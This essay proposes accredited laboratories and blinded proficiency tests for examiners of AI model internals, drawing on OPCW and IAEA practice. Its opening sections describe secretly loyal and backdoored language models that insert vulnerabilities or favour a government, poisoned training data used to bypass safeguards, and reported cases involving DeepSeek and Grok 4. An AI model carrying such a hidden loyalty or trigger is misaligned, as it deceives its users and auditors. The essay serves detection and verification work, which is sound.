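# Accredited laboratories and blinded proficiency tests for examiners of AI model internals

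## What would an examiner of AI model internals have to establish in a treaty dispute?

A proficiency test assesses an examiner on samples whose contents the organiser knows. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning chemical weapons, already relies on such tests. It sends samples for analysis only to laboratories it has designated, and OPCW's *Designated Laboratories* explains that laboratories must pass regular proficiency tests to earn and keep that status. No treaty body has a similar system for examiners of AI model internals, which are the numbers that a model consists of and computes with, as opposed to its input and output text. Whether a treaty body could set one up depends on what governments would want such an examiner to find.

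### A hypothetical dispute

Suppose a treaty forbids its members to train an AI model with a secret loyalty to a government, or to let a company on their territory do so. No such treaty exists, and the two states in this example are invented. A company in State B sells a language model abroad, and ministries in State A use it to draft briefings and write software. Officials in State A notice that the drafts become lenient toward State B whenever they discuss a border negotiation between the two countries, and that some of the code written for State A's defence contractors has security holes. State A files a complaint. State B replies that every model has odd political leanings and sometimes writes bad code. The treaty lets inspectors examine the model at a secure site in State B, so the treaty organisation must choose an examiner and then decide what to conclude from the report.

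*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* calls a model secretly loyal when someone has intentionally caused it to advance a particular actor's interests and has not disclosed this to the people who operate, audit or use it. That actor, called the principal, could be a government, a company or a single executive. The loyalty could stay dormant until a password appears, or the model could look for opportunities in every conversation. The model might then take one fixed action, such as inserting a particular vulnerability, or do whatever it judges most useful to the principal. State A's complaint about soft drafts and leaky code suggests a broad loyalty, but it is also consistent with two unrelated defects.

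### Weights, activations and the tools for reading them

A language model is a long list of numbers, called weights, together with instructions for multiplying and adding them. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every user and every prompt. The model splits a prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a row of numbers, and passes the rows through a series of layers, each of which changes them using its own weights. These intermediate numbers, called activations, differ from prompt to prompt and are lost once the answer is finished unless someone records them.

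An inspector who has the weights can therefore produce activations at will, by running the model on any prompt and saving the intermediate values, whereas a customer with a chat window sees neither weights nor activations. But both are unlabelled numbers, so nobody can search them for the name of State B. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes activations as billions of values that are notoriously hard to interpret. Researchers have built several tools for interpreting them, and four come up constantly.

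The simplest method is the linear probe. The examiner collects activations from two known kinds of prompt, such as those answered honestly and those answered deceptively, and fits a weighted sum of the activations that is high for one kind and low for the other. Applying the same sum to the activations from a new prompt gives a score. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) cites earlier work in which simple probes detected "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears, and adds that it is still unknown whether this result extends to deceptive models with adversarial training.

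A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each row of activations as a sum of a few entries, called features, from a long learned dictionary. The hypothesis is that a feature corresponds to something a person can name, such as flattery or a country, more often than a single number in the row does. The examiner looks at which features are active and on which texts.

Steering changes a model's activations instead of reading them. The examiner takes the difference between the activations on two contrasting prompts, adds it to the activations while the model processes a different prompt, and observes how the answer changes. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built one such difference from pairs of honest and dishonest responses, to push models towards revealing behaviours they would not otherwise disclose.

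An activation oracle is a second language model that takes activations as part of its input and answers questions about them in plain English. Karvonen and colleagues tested one on models trained to hint at a secret word, such as "tree", without ever using it. They recorded a model's activations as it ran, inserted them into the oracle's prompt in place of dummy tokens, and asked the oracle for the word.

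### What the internals can and cannot settle

The treaty organisation would want its examiner to establish whether the model has a hidden objective, what that objective is, how certain the finding is, and whether someone put the objective there on purpose. These questions need different evidence, though State A will tend to treat them as one.

A model's internals are clearly relevant to whether it has a hidden objective. They may also reveal what other audits miss. Lamerton and Roger trained narrow loyalties into small models and found that audits using only the models' inputs and outputs mostly missed them. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* gives the examiner a fairly definite target, which is whether the model gives one entity a special status in guiding its actions, compared with similar entities. In the running case, the examiner could give the model the same negotiation brief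 with State B, then State C, then State D as the counterpart, and compare the activations. But any competent model knows a good deal about State B, and the agenda says that a loyalty may be hard to tell apart from ordinary knowledge. It adds that a loyalty with a narrow trigger may leave a fainter trace. A report of "nothing found" therefore can't rule out a loyalty, because the examiner has activations only for the prompts that somebody thought to run.

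An examiner has to say what the objective is, because the treaty bans one thing in particular and a finding that something is hidden in the model would not amount to a breach. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, distinguish systematic ideological bias, backdoors (a trigger phrase sets off a fixed bad behaviour) and secret loyalties, in rising order of sophistication. Outsiders already measure bias. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, reported that models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek gave four times as many inaccurate and misleading answers as US models on a set of politically sensitive questions, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, has since published a comparison of models by what it calls a "CCP alignment score" (CCP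 is the Chinese Communist Party). These measurements of outputs describe a slant, which can come from slanted training text with no concealed purpose behind it, so State B's first reply to the complaint is plausible. Examining internals could add evidence. If an examiner used steering to weaken whatever in the model represents State B, and both the soft drafts and the faulty code went away, that would be decent evidence of a common cause centred on State B.

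None of the four tools can show by itself how certain a finding is. Karvonen and colleagues report that their oracle is frequently wrong and, because it was not trained to express uncertainty, often answers even when its confidence is low. On the secret-word models it named the word 21% of the time, which is a large improvement on the 4% of the best earlier tool that reads internals but still far too unreliable to put before a treaty body. *Building Better Activation Oracles (2026)* describes a subtler problem called text inversion, in which an oracle reconstructs the surrounding text from the activations and answers from that text. Given activations from a prompt about the border talks, it might report a preoccupation with State B simply because the prompt was about State B. Measuring how often an examiner makes this sort of mistake requires cases with known answers, which further work on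 the disputed model cannot provide. These cases must include clean models, which have no planted objective and on which any accusation is a false positive.

Model internals are least useful for establishing intent. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* describes a test that closely resembles State A's complaint. The security firm asked DeepSeek-R1 for payment-processing code and got a secure program. When the prompt added that the code was for a financial institution based in Tibet, the model wrote secret values into the program, extracted user data insecurely, and produced code that was not valid in its programming language. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to do this, Lawfare reports, although the results might suggest a planted trigger. The firm guesses that training the model to favour the Chinese Communist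 Party may have accidentally taught it negative associations with words such as "Uyghurs". An examiner who found that association in the activations could not tell from it whether the developer had intended it. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* describes a similar case in which Grok 4 consulted Elon Musk's stated views before answering some political questions. Its developer, xAI, called this unintended.

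Even proof that someone planted a loyalty in a model does not establish who did it. Banerjee and Aarne list states, insiders, misaligned AI agents and terrorist groups as possible culprits, and note that poisoned training data can bias a model without leaving obvious traces in it. In 2025, by their account, an outside security researcher known as "Pliny the Liberator" placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek R1 used for training, and the text let users bypass the model's safeguards. State B could therefore say, perhaps truthfully, that a third country planted the loyalty to embarrass it. To test that claim, an examiner would need records of what data went into training and logs of who had access to the systems, which Banerjee and Aarne want developers to keep anyway.

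How much this matters depends on how the treaty is worded. The research agenda's definition includes the word "intentionally", so under it an examiner of internals could never establish a breach alone. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a conference abstract on the same agenda, defines a secretly loyal model only by what it does and by the lack of disclosure. A treaty using that definition would be much easier to enforce, but it would sometimes hold State B responsible for an accident or for another country's sabotage. It would probably be cleaner for the examiner to report whether a secret loyalty is present, what it is, and how confident they are in those findings, and for other inspectors to investigate who did it.

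### Why competence needs evidence of its own

State A cannot check the examiner's reading because it does not have the model's weights. State B's company has the weights and could rerun every tool, but State A has no reason to believe what the company reports. The treaty organisation's diplomats cannot check the reading either, because deciding whether a feature represents "State B's interests" takes the same expertise they hired the examiner for. An activation oracle makes checking harder because, as Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge, it gives an answer without exposing the reasoning or mechanism behind it.

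So the report depends on the standing of the person who wrote it, which is easy to attack. In NIST's announcement of CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation, the US commerce secretary presented it as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and declared that American AI dominates. After that, a Chinese official would hardly need a technical argument to dismiss the evaluation, even if it was sound. The same problem exists within a single country. An essay in Policy Gradients observes that the only US agencies positioned to monitor models for secret loyalties belong to the executive branch, which has the means and motive to plant them.

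If an examiner had correctly cleared a long run of clean models in blinded tests, where the examiner does not know the right answer, State B could no longer say that the examiner sees loyalties everywhere. The examiner could still be partisan, since a skilled expert can be dishonest. But State B would have to allege bad faith, which is a more serious charge and one that a second examiner from a neutral country can help to test.

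### Method, laboratory and examiner

The question "Is this finding competent?" can mean three things, which people often confuse. Two standards issued jointly by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) help to distinguish them. ISO/IEC 17025, *General requirements for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories* (2017), sets out what a laboratory must do to show that it works competently, impartially and consistently. ISO/IEC 17043, *Conformity assessment* (2023), does the same for organisations that run proficiency tests.

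Validating a method means showing that it is good enough for an intended use. The laboratory standard gives the example of a procedure for measuring nitrogen in water, which a laboratory may also validate for human blood serum. Taking a probe that works on small open models, each with a single behaviour trained in, and using it on State B's commercial model is a roughly similar change of use. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own results, since their test models differ from the originals in one or two narrow ways and realistic training changes a model far more richly.

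Accreditation is formal recognition by an outside body that a laboratory is competent to carry out named procedures. Under ISO/IEC 17025, a laboratory must document its range of activities and may claim conformity only for those. It must also write down what competence each job requires, monitor its staff against those requirements, and identify risks to its impartiality, including those that arise from ownership or funding. The standard is not limited to chemistry and sets no minimum laboratory size, so three researchers with rented processors could in principle apply. But an accredited laboratory that followed an unreliable procedure faithfully would still produce unreliable findings. Designation is a further step, in which a treaty organisation decides that a laboratory may handle its real samples. The OPCW usually expects ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation first, and it runs its own proficiency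 tests under accreditation to ISO/IEC 17043.

The proficiency test assesses the examiners themselves. Two examiners may have the same weights and the same oracle, but one may ask better questions or know to discount an answer that merely echoes the prompt. Using a validated method in an accredited laboratory does not guarantee that an examiner will notice such an answer.

In an established field, method validation and proficiency testing support one another. ISO/IEC 17043 notes that exercises for evaluating a method do not usually count as proficiency testing, because the competence of the participating laboratories has to be established beforehand. That order is hard to follow for model internals, because validating methods takes competent laboratories, testing laboratories takes validated methods, and the field has neither. Models with a planted objective could help, because the organiser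 trained the model and so knows the answer without relying on anyone's reading of it. Sheshadri and colleagues have released 56 models with planted behaviours, including "secret geopolitical loyalties", and other researchers have run auditing games, in which one team plants a behaviour and another searches for it blind. A treaty organisation could start testing examiners on such models before anyone has a validated method, but it would not know whether a failure was due to a poor examiner or inadequate tools.

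## How does the chemical weapons treaty test and designate laboratories?

The OPCW had an easier start than a treaty body for AI would have. When it ran its first official tests in the 1990s, chemists already had methods they trusted, and Finland's foreign ministry had published recommended procedures for this kind of analysis in 1994. Under the OPCW's *Revised Standard Operating Procedure for Evaluation of the Results* (1998), graders compare a laboratory's work with those procedures to find out why it missed something. The OPCW can therefore usually attribute a failure to the laboratory rather than to the state of chemistry.

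The laboratory receives some soil or water and must report which chemicals relevant to the treaty are in it. It doesn't have to measure the amounts. The task is open-ended, much as an examination of a model would be, because a very large number of chemicals are relevant and the laboratory isn't given a short list to check for.

### From a first attempt to designation

Any laboratory in a member state can apply. According to the OPCW, most begin with a preparatory exercise called the Chemical Analysis Competency Test. They can also ask for help through an OPCW programme that pairs them with an experienced laboratory and exchanges staff between the two. Algeria's forensic institute, for example, received this help from a Finnish and a German laboratory before it was designated (OPCW, 2024).

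A laboratory can then enter an official test on a trial basis. It analyses the same samples as the other participants, but the OPCW does not grade it. Five laboratories did this in the 58th test, which ran from October 2025 to March 2026. The OPCW (2026) has published the results by laboratory name. Tanzania's government laboratory reported six of the seven chemicals in the samples but supported none of them well enough to earn credit. A Moroccan police laboratory and two Polish laboratories got all seven. The OPCW had already designated one of the Polish laboratories, which had earned a poor grade in the previous test, so it may have wanted to check its fixes without risking another poor grade.

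To be designated, a laboratory needs ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation that covers the analysis of chemical warfare agents and related compounds. It must also have taken part in at least three of the last five official tests. In the last three tests it took, it must have earned three As, or two As and a B, according to the OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026). Requiring three good results in a row makes a laboratory less likely to qualify by luck.

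The OPCW (2025) gave one candidate, Slovakia's military laboratory, a C in the 56th test. The laboratory improved to a B in the 57th, whose results the OPCW (2025) published five months later, and to an A in the 58th. These grades are not enough for it to apply for designation, but an A in the next test would make its last three grades B, A, A, and it could then apply if it has the right accreditation.

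This takes more than a year even for a laboratory that passes every test. The OPCW holds two tests a year, and under its schedule for 2026 and 2027 (OPCW, 2025), a laboratory that opened its first samples in April 2026 would discuss its third set of results in July 2027.

A designated laboratory must then show once per calendar year that it has kept its skills, normally by taking a test, though it can instead help the OPCW run one. Since 2016, laboratories busy with real cases have had a further exception, because member states accepted that compulsory tests were a heavy burden on them. Under the OPCW's *Additional Guidelines on the Designation of Laboratories* (2015), a laboratory that does good work on real samples can earn an A for the next test without taking it. It must have correctly identified the chemicals in control samples that the OPCW sent with the real ones, written a report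 up to test standard, and done at least as much work as a test requires. This exception may explain why France's laboratory has As for both the 56th and the 58th tests although it does not appear among the participants in either.

### What the laboratory receives

Konopski, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *OPCW Proficiency Test*, describe the eighth test, held in late 2000. Their team at the OPCW's own laboratory analysed the same samples as the participants, under the same deadline, to learn where the difficulties were. A senior chemist who normally did this work stayed out of the analysis because he had been present when another laboratory prepared the samples.

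Three samples arrived: water, soil, and an extract from a wipe. The preparing laboratory had made them hard to analyze. The soil was full of fuel oil, and the water contained polyethylene glycols, common industrial compounds that overwhelm the instruments. Each sample came with a blank, which was the same soil, water or extract without the added chemicals (called spiking chemicals). In slides for a 2026 conference, Atas adds that laboratories now also get a control, a sample containing known chemicals.

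The team's routine first screen of the water found almost nothing. It missed two relevant compounds because they did not move into the extraction solvent and the instrument could detect them only after a further chemical treatment. The team then made its own reference sample of each chemical it found and checked that the reference behaved identically to the chemical in the test sample. Its final list was consistent with the organiser's.

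Blanks would also be useful to an examiner of AI models. The nearest equivalent is a copy of the model that has gone through the same training without the planted objective, which the builder of a test model can easily make. In the dispute between State A and State B, the examiner might have no blank unless State B's company had kept a suitable earlier version and agreed to hand it over. The OPCW labels its blanks, so they help the laboratory, but an unlabelled clean model could test whether an examiner reports a planted objective that isn't there.

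### How the scoring works

The treaty's members adopted the scoring rules in May 1997, in the OPCW's *Criteria for Acceptable Performance of Laboratories in Proficiency Testing* (1997). A laboratory has 15 calendar days after the samples arrive. It must identify each chemical with at least two different analysis techniques that give consistent results, and it must attach all the data behind the identification. It gets one point for each correct identification and loses one for each chemical it misses. If it reports a single false positive, it fails the test.

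If the samples contain *n* chemicals and a laboratory gets credit for *k* of them, its score is *k* − (*n* − *k*), or 2*k* − *n*. The letter grades that the OPCW now publishes fit this formula. A laboratory gets an A for identifying every chemical, a B for missing one, a C for missing more than one but still identifying more than half (a positive score), and a D for identifying fewer than half (a negative score). With seven chemicals, four correct identifications give a score of 1 and a C, while three give −1 and a D.

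The F grade is separate from this scale. In the 57th test, Algeria's laboratory correctly identified six of seven chemicals, which would normally have earned a B, but it got an F because it also reported a sulfonic acid that the OPCW classed as a false positive. This severity makes sense because the OPCW's reports can amount to accusing a government of using chemical weapons. A laboratory that reports an impurity or breakdown product of an added chemical gets no credit for it, but does not fail. In the 58th test, participants reported five chemicals that the OPCW classed as non-scoring, and nobody received an F.

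The two-technique rule is stricter than it first looks. A gas chromatograph separates a mixture into its parts, and a mass spectrometer attached to it weighs the fragments of each part. The OPCW does not accept results from two types of mass spectrometer attached to gas chromatographs as two techniques. Nor does it accept two readings from one instrument, such as the fragments and the time the substance took to pass through. The aim is presumably to stop one source of error from producing both pieces of evidence. (The rule applies inside each laboratory, separately from the requirement to send real samples to more than one.)

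Anyone writing a similar rule for model internals would have to define what counts as a different technique. A linear probe and an activation oracle that read the activations from the same layer on the same prompts could both misclassify a model's knowledge of State B as loyalty to it, even though they look like separate tools. Steering is a better candidate for a second technique because it tests a prediction about the model's behaviour, but someone would still need to check how often the two techniques give wrong results on the same cases.

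Under the 1998 procedure, a laboratory can also fail for a correct answer reached through faulty analysis. A chemical may really be present in a sample as a trace impurity. If a laboratory reports it only because it misread the data from one of the added chemicals, the OPCW treats the report as a false positive. A similar rule would be useful for testing activation oracles, which can name the right objective after merely reconstructing the prompt.

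The OPCW decides in advance how exact an answer must be. For nerve agents and related chemicals, a laboratory need not determine the precise arrangement of some side chains, but it must fully identify the group bonded directly to the phosphorus atom, and a generic answer for that group counts as a miss. A test for AI examiners would need a similar rule, set in advance, for whether "the model favours a foreign government" earns the point when the planted objective was loyalty to State B on border questions only.

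Most of this is still in place. The OPCW now runs its tests under internal instructions last revised in April 2025, and in recent results it still gives an F for a false positive and treats weakly supported findings as misses. In WiredGov's *A quarter century of chemical weapons prevention*, a scientist at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory describes the same 15 days, with work at weekends. The OPCW's own staff seem to have taken over more of the grading. The OPCW wrote that a Brazilian laboratory "evaluated the results" of the 56th test, but since the 57th it has called the outside laboratory an "evaluation assistance laboratory" that submits a technical review. Participants also now get two weeks to respond to their grades, up from a minimum of one week in 1998.

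### What the 58th test graded

The results of three recent tests vary widely. The table leaves out trial participants and the laboratories that helped run each test.

| Test | Added chemicals | Regular participants | A | B | C | D | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56th (October 2024 to March 2025) | 8 | 24 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 1 (late report) |
| 57th (April to August 2025) | 7 | 17 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 3 | 2 (one false positive, one late report) |
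| 58th (October 2025 to March 2026) | 7 | 25 | 12 | 8 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

The seven chemicals in the 58th proficiency test included thiodiglycol, which forms when mustard gas breaks down in water. Of the 25 regular participants, 22 reported all seven chemicals, but only 12 got an A.

Laboratories lost credit mostly because their supporting data were inadequate. Of the eight laboratories with a B, seven reported every chemical but lost a point because their data for one were too thin. The eighth, the Japanese army's laboratory, failed to report a chemical. Hungary's military laboratory reported all seven chemicals, received credit for none, and got a D. Across all 25 participants, the OPCW results add up to 28 lost identifications. In 23 of them the laboratory reported the right chemical but did not prove it, and in the other five it did not report the chemical.

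One chemical, a thiomorpholine compound, accounts for nine of those 23 failures of proof. A Malaysian defence laboratory, which reported only four chemicals and got a D, received its single point for that compound. So a laboratory may be better at spotting chemicals than at documenting them, or the reverse.

The documentation rules are demanding because graders consider only the report that arrived before the deadline. The laboratory cannot send a correction afterwards, and the graders cannot ask for clarification. For each identification, the laboratory must show an "unbroken chain of evidence" from the sample, through every step of its preparation, to the measurement, and must show that the blank did not contain the same substance. Under the OPCW's 1998 procedure, a gas chromatography signal must be more than five times the background noise, and the substance must emerge within 20 seconds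 of the time an authentic specimen takes.

A treaty body that tested AI examiners could adopt this part of the system almost unchanged. It could require the prompts, the recorded activations, the settings of every tool, and the results of running the same procedure on a comparison model, and give no credit for a correct answer without them. An examiner who talked to a model for a week and developed a sound hunch that it favoured State B would score zero. In a treaty dispute, State B will look for a reason to reject the report and could easily dismiss a hunch, so the rule makes sense even if it seems harsh as a test of who is good at finding things.

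The 58th test also gives some evidence that designation reflects lasting skill. Eleven of the 12 As went to laboratories that were already designated, and the other went to Slovakia's. Three designated laboratories took the test without getting an A, and all three had received a C or a D in the previous two tests. Laboratories that take these tests every year may simply have become good at them. The grades can't distinguish this from skill at real casework, because every participant knew it was being graded.

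### Who prepares the samples and who marks the answers

The OPCW relies on volunteer laboratories from the network it tests. One designated laboratory prepares and ships the samples, and another helps evaluate the reports. In the 58th test, a South Korean defence laboratory prepared the samples and a Spanish one did the technical review. Neither took the test, but each received an A for its work. The 1998 procedure also requires the evaluating laboratory to analyse the samples itself, so that it knows firsthand what the instruments can show.

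Under this arrangement, a government's laboratory could mark down a rival's work. To prevent this, the OPCW replaces laboratory names with code numbers before the evaluator sees the reports. Participants also have to delete their analysts' names and write only in English, since a phrase in another language could identify them. The OPCW restores the laboratories' names when it publishes the grades.

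The OPCW pairs laboratories across political lines. It scheduled a Belgian laboratory to prepare the 59th test and a Chinese military research institute to help evaluate it, and gave the same roles for the 60th to a Norwegian laboratory and the American Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Laboratories from China, Russia, Iran, Britain and the United States all got As in the 58th test, which is some evidence that rival governments can accept a common marking scheme. Chemistry makes this easier, because the organiser knows what went into the soil and the evaluator can check a spectrum against a reference specimen. The meaning of a feature in a language model would leave more room for dispute.

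A laboratory can object to its grade. The OPCW circulates a preliminary evaluation and discusses it with the laboratories at a meeting. For the 58th test, the meeting took place on 10 February 2026, online and at the OPCW's centre near The Hague, and each laboratory then had two weeks to comment and state whether it accepted its grade. Under the 1998 procedure, experts assess the comments and change the report where they see fit. The graders accept no new evidence, so an objection can only argue that they misread what the laboratory had already sent.

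### What happens after a bad grade

A laboratory that makes an error must investigate it and send the OPCW a detailed report on the cause and what it has done to fix it before it can enter another test. This applies to false positives, missed chemicals and findings that lacked data, so even a laboratory with a B has to write a report. If the remedies fail, the 1997 criteria allow the Director-General, who heads the OPCW, to reconsider the laboratory's certification.

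Writing the report does not guarantee that a laboratory fixes the problem. In the 56th test, 16 of the 23 laboratories that submitted results failed to report a compound called N,N-diisopropylethanimidamide. The 57th test included a close chemical relative, and at least 11 of 16 laboratories failed to report it. Seven laboratories missed both. They had little time between tests, because the OPCW published its evaluation of the 56th on 21 March 2025 and the 57th began in April. An Indian laboratory that had missed the compound in the 56th test did identify its relative in the 57th, so some fixes can be quick.

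Examiners of AI models would probably find these reports harder to write. A chemist can often trace a missed chemical to an unsuitable detector or an incomplete library of reference data, but an examiner who missed a planted objective may not know whether the tools were at fault. That difficulty might be reason enough to require the reports, because the treaty body could compare them to see which failures the whole field shares.

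If a designated laboratory fails a test, the OPCW can suspend it without removing its title, or withdraw the designation. Either way, the Director-General stops sending it real samples, though it may still do other work for the organisation.

As of 23 March 2026, the OPCW listed 29 designated laboratories in 24 states and had temporarily suspended four of them, leaving 25 that could receive real samples. The suspended four are presumably the laboratories in India, Japan, Poland and Romania whose last three grades included a C or a D, since all the others met the standard. India's other designated laboratory has straight As. The list changes with new results, and participants were due to discuss the 59th test in July 2026.

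When Algeria's laboratory was designated in 2024, the country's ambassador to the OPCW said that Africa now had a designated laboratory of its own. The laboratory got a B in its next test and an F for a false positive in the one after that, which is probably why it lost its place. No African laboratory appears on the March 2026 list. The OPCW has evidently been willing to enforce its rules even when the result is politically awkward. A treaty body for AI would have to decide whether to do the same the first time an examiner from an under-represented region failed.

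### Separate tests for separate skills

The designation described above covers environmental samples such as soil and water. Laboratories need a separate designation, with its own tests, to analyse blood or urine from people who may have been exposed, because this work requires more sensitive instruments and staff who know how to handle biological material. Member states set up this second designation through the OPCW's *Designation of Laboratories for the Analysis of Authentic Biomedical Samples* (2015). The OPCW (2025) completed its tenth official biomedical test in August 2025.

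The OPCW's test for toxins made by living things is still at the trial stage after ten years of work. It organised seven exercises and one trial test between 2016 and 2024, then a second trial on ricin, a poison from castor beans, and announced the results of the second trial in March 2026 (OPCW, 2026). The OPCW started this work with its own laboratory, an established marking scheme and two decades of practice in testing chemists, but a body that wanted to test examiners of AI models would have none of these.

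## How can laboratories be tested without knowing it?

Every laboratory in an OPCW test knows it is being tested. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that governments do not divert nuclear material to weapons, also relies on laboratories in its member states, but it hides samples with known contents among the real ones. A laboratory that can't tell them apart has to treat every sample as a possible test.

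### How a swipe sample reaches the laboratory

The IAEA's sampling method began at a bombed nuclear site in Iraq in the 1990s, where inspectors could not collect their usual samples. The IAEA's *Swipe Check* reports that they wiped objects from the ruins with cotton towels and found traces of uranium ranging from depleted to highly enriched. Inspectors now carry sealed kits containing gloves, bags and six to ten cotton swipes. They wipe surfaces at a reactor or enrichment plant, bag the cloths, and send them to the IAEA's laboratories at Seibersdorf in Austria. Instruments there can detect less than a trillionth of a gram of uranium or plutonium, so a swipe can reveal work that a government never declared, even after someone has cleaned the room.

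At Seibersdorf, staff replace the names of the country and site with a code and screen each cloth for radioactive elements without damaging it. Most of the cloths then go to other laboratories, because the IAEA's own can handle at most 20% of them, according to *The IAEA Network of Analytical Laboratories (NWAL) and the Need to Expand* (Balsley, Humphrey and Baude, 2024). The IAEA typically requests two kinds of analysis at once, according to *Swipe check* (Dixit, 2016), an earlier version of the IAEA's article. Particle analysis measures the isotopes (lighter and heavier forms) of uranium in single specks, and bulk analysis measures everything on the cloth together. The laboratories' results go into a secure database. IAEA analysts compare them with what the government declared, and a group of inspectors and other specialists then assesses the country's compliance, according to *Life cycle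 of a sample* (Wagman).

The IAEA puts blind quality-control samples into the same shipments as real swipes and compares the laboratories' measurements of them with its own standards. It removes the labels from real swipes for confidentiality and identifies them only by a code, so it can disguise a control sample without inventing a background for it. The lack of labels also makes it harder for a laboratory to bias its results in favour of a friendly government, which is useful in a network with members in China, Russia and the United States.

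Blind tests need material of known composition, which few laboratories can make. The US government's Savannah River National Laboratory (SRNL) runs one of three programmes in the world that the IAEA has qualified to make reference particles, according to SRNL's *Network of Analytical Laboratories*. These are micrometre-sized grains containing precisely known amounts of uranium and plutonium, which other laboratories use to check their measurements. A treaty body for AI would need comparable suppliers that could train a test model to a specification and keep the work secret.

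### Joining the network and staying in it

The network has 26 qualified laboratories from 13 countries and the European Commission, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). Each laboratory qualifies for particular kinds of work, such as analysing environmental samples or nuclear material, or making reference materials. Wagman counts 16 outside laboratories qualified for environmental samples, which include swipes.

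A laboratory usually takes two to five years to join, and the IAEA looks for candidates that already have suitable equipment and experience. Balsley and colleagues say the IAEA urgently needs more capacity. The number of environmental samples doubled in a decade, from about 300 to 600 a year, while the number of laboratories barely grew. The average sample now takes a month longer to process than in 2019. Hidden samples presumably add to the queue, since each one takes time a laboratory could have spent on a real sample.

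An OPCW test grades what a laboratory can do in one fortnight. The IAEA's hidden samples arrive with the ordinary work, so evidence about a laboratory accumulates between formal exercises. Because the results are numerical, the IAEA can in principle notice a laboratory's uranium ratios drifting from the known values before the error is large enough to change a conclusion about a country. The IAEA also runs regular exercises in which laboratories compare their measurements, and it assesses measurement quality every year. However, its account of this programme gives no error rates, whereas the OPCW publishes grades by laboratory name, so a government that distrusted the IAEA's network would have to take the agency's word for its quality.

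Examiners of AI models would be harder to monitor continuously, because a report that a model is "probably loyal to State B" contains no measurement that could be checked for a half-percent drift. A treaty body could track the share of planted objectives that each examiner finds, but it would need many test models to distinguish a real decline from chance.

### Do laboratories do better when they know?

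Hidden samples take a lot of work to arrange, but declared tests have given a misleading picture of medical laboratories. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing*, a law review article, describes a study in which the US Centers for Disease Control gave laboratories both declared tests and tests disguised as ordinary specimens with fake documents. Most of the laboratories had perfect scores on the declared tests, but the same laboratories scored at least 27 percentage points lower on the disguised ones. Laboratories had been giving declared samples to their most experienced staff, analysing them repeatedly, or sending them to another laboratory.

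Drug-testing laboratories also scored well on declared tests in the 1980s. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported accuracy of 90% to 95% in one programme with about 350 participants and 94.9% in another with 465. *Assessment of laboratory quality in urine drug testing* (Davis, Hawks and Blanke, 1988) describes a pilot study that tested 50 commercial laboratories with both declared and undeclared samples. The researchers collected drug-free urine, added common drugs to some of it at levels typical of casual use, and left the rest clean to catch false positives. The laboratories were volunteers, so some of the worst may not have taken part. A treaty body could copy this design by giving the same examiners declared and undeclared test models of similar difficulty, to measure how far its declared tests overstate ordinary performance.

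The gap between performance on declared tests and on real cases would probably be smaller in a treaty dispute than in a busy clinic. An examiner studying State B's model would also call in the best people and run every test several times, because the case would be the most important of the year. But an examiner taking a declared test knows there is a right answer, and may keep looking after they would have given up on a real model.

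Declared tests also do not catch dishonest examiners. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma* describes the case of Annie Dookhan, a chemist at the Massachusetts state crime laboratory who reported on evidence she had not tested and added drugs to vials that had tested negative. Courts dismissed charges in 36,000 drug cases as a result. An examiner who meant to slant a report against State B would work honestly on any model they knew was a test. This is a strong reason to use undeclared tests, because bad faith is what State B is most likely to allege once an examiner has proved competent.

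### Houston's fake cases

Crime laboratories long considered undeclared tests impractical. When the Houston Forensic Science Center (2016) expanded its programme, it said that analysts in every crime laboratory in the country knew when they were taking a proficiency test. Houston had started a year earlier with four fake blood samples. By the end of 2018 its analysts had completed about 900 fake cases in six of the laboratory's seven sections, according to *Solving Daubert's Dilemma*, and managers wanted fake cases to make up 5% of the caseload. Analysts know that the programme exists but not which cases are fake.

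To create a fake blood-alcohol case, the laboratory's quality staff buy blood with a known alcohol content, put two tubes in a standard police kit, and invent a driver. The paperwork is harder, because it needs the name of a real officer who has agreed to help and a police case number that fits the current sequence. The kit then goes to the police property room, so that it reaches the analyst by the usual route. Analysts still caught some of the fakes because the handwriting was more legible than a police officer's, so the quality staff now fill in the forms with their nondominant hands. Another time, an employee unknowingly put several fakes with nearly consecutive numbers into one rack, and the analyst spotted them immediately.

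Other evidence is harder to fake. A fingerprint specialist recognised one test because "no one holds a crowbar like this", and a firearms examiner recognised a gun she had handled before because it "smelled familiar". The staff once fired bullets into a cow's liver to make them look less pristine.

Analysts nevertheless recognised few of the tests. They identified as tests fewer than 5% of 317 blood cases, four of 141 fingerprint cases, and 51 of 901 cases (about 6%) across all sections. In a smaller Dutch police study, firearms examiners recognised three of 21 fakes hidden among 779 real cases. They recognised these three because each combined cartridge cases from more than one gun, which real requests seldom did.

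These rates are minimums, because an organiser only learns that an analyst has recognised a test if the analyst reports it. Houston encourages reporting with a bet in which an analyst who correctly identifies a fake wins a $10 coffee card from the director, and one who guesses wrong owes him a dollar. The description of Houston's programme in *Solving Daubert's Dilemma* rests mainly on interviews with the laboratory's managers, who have reason to think well of it.

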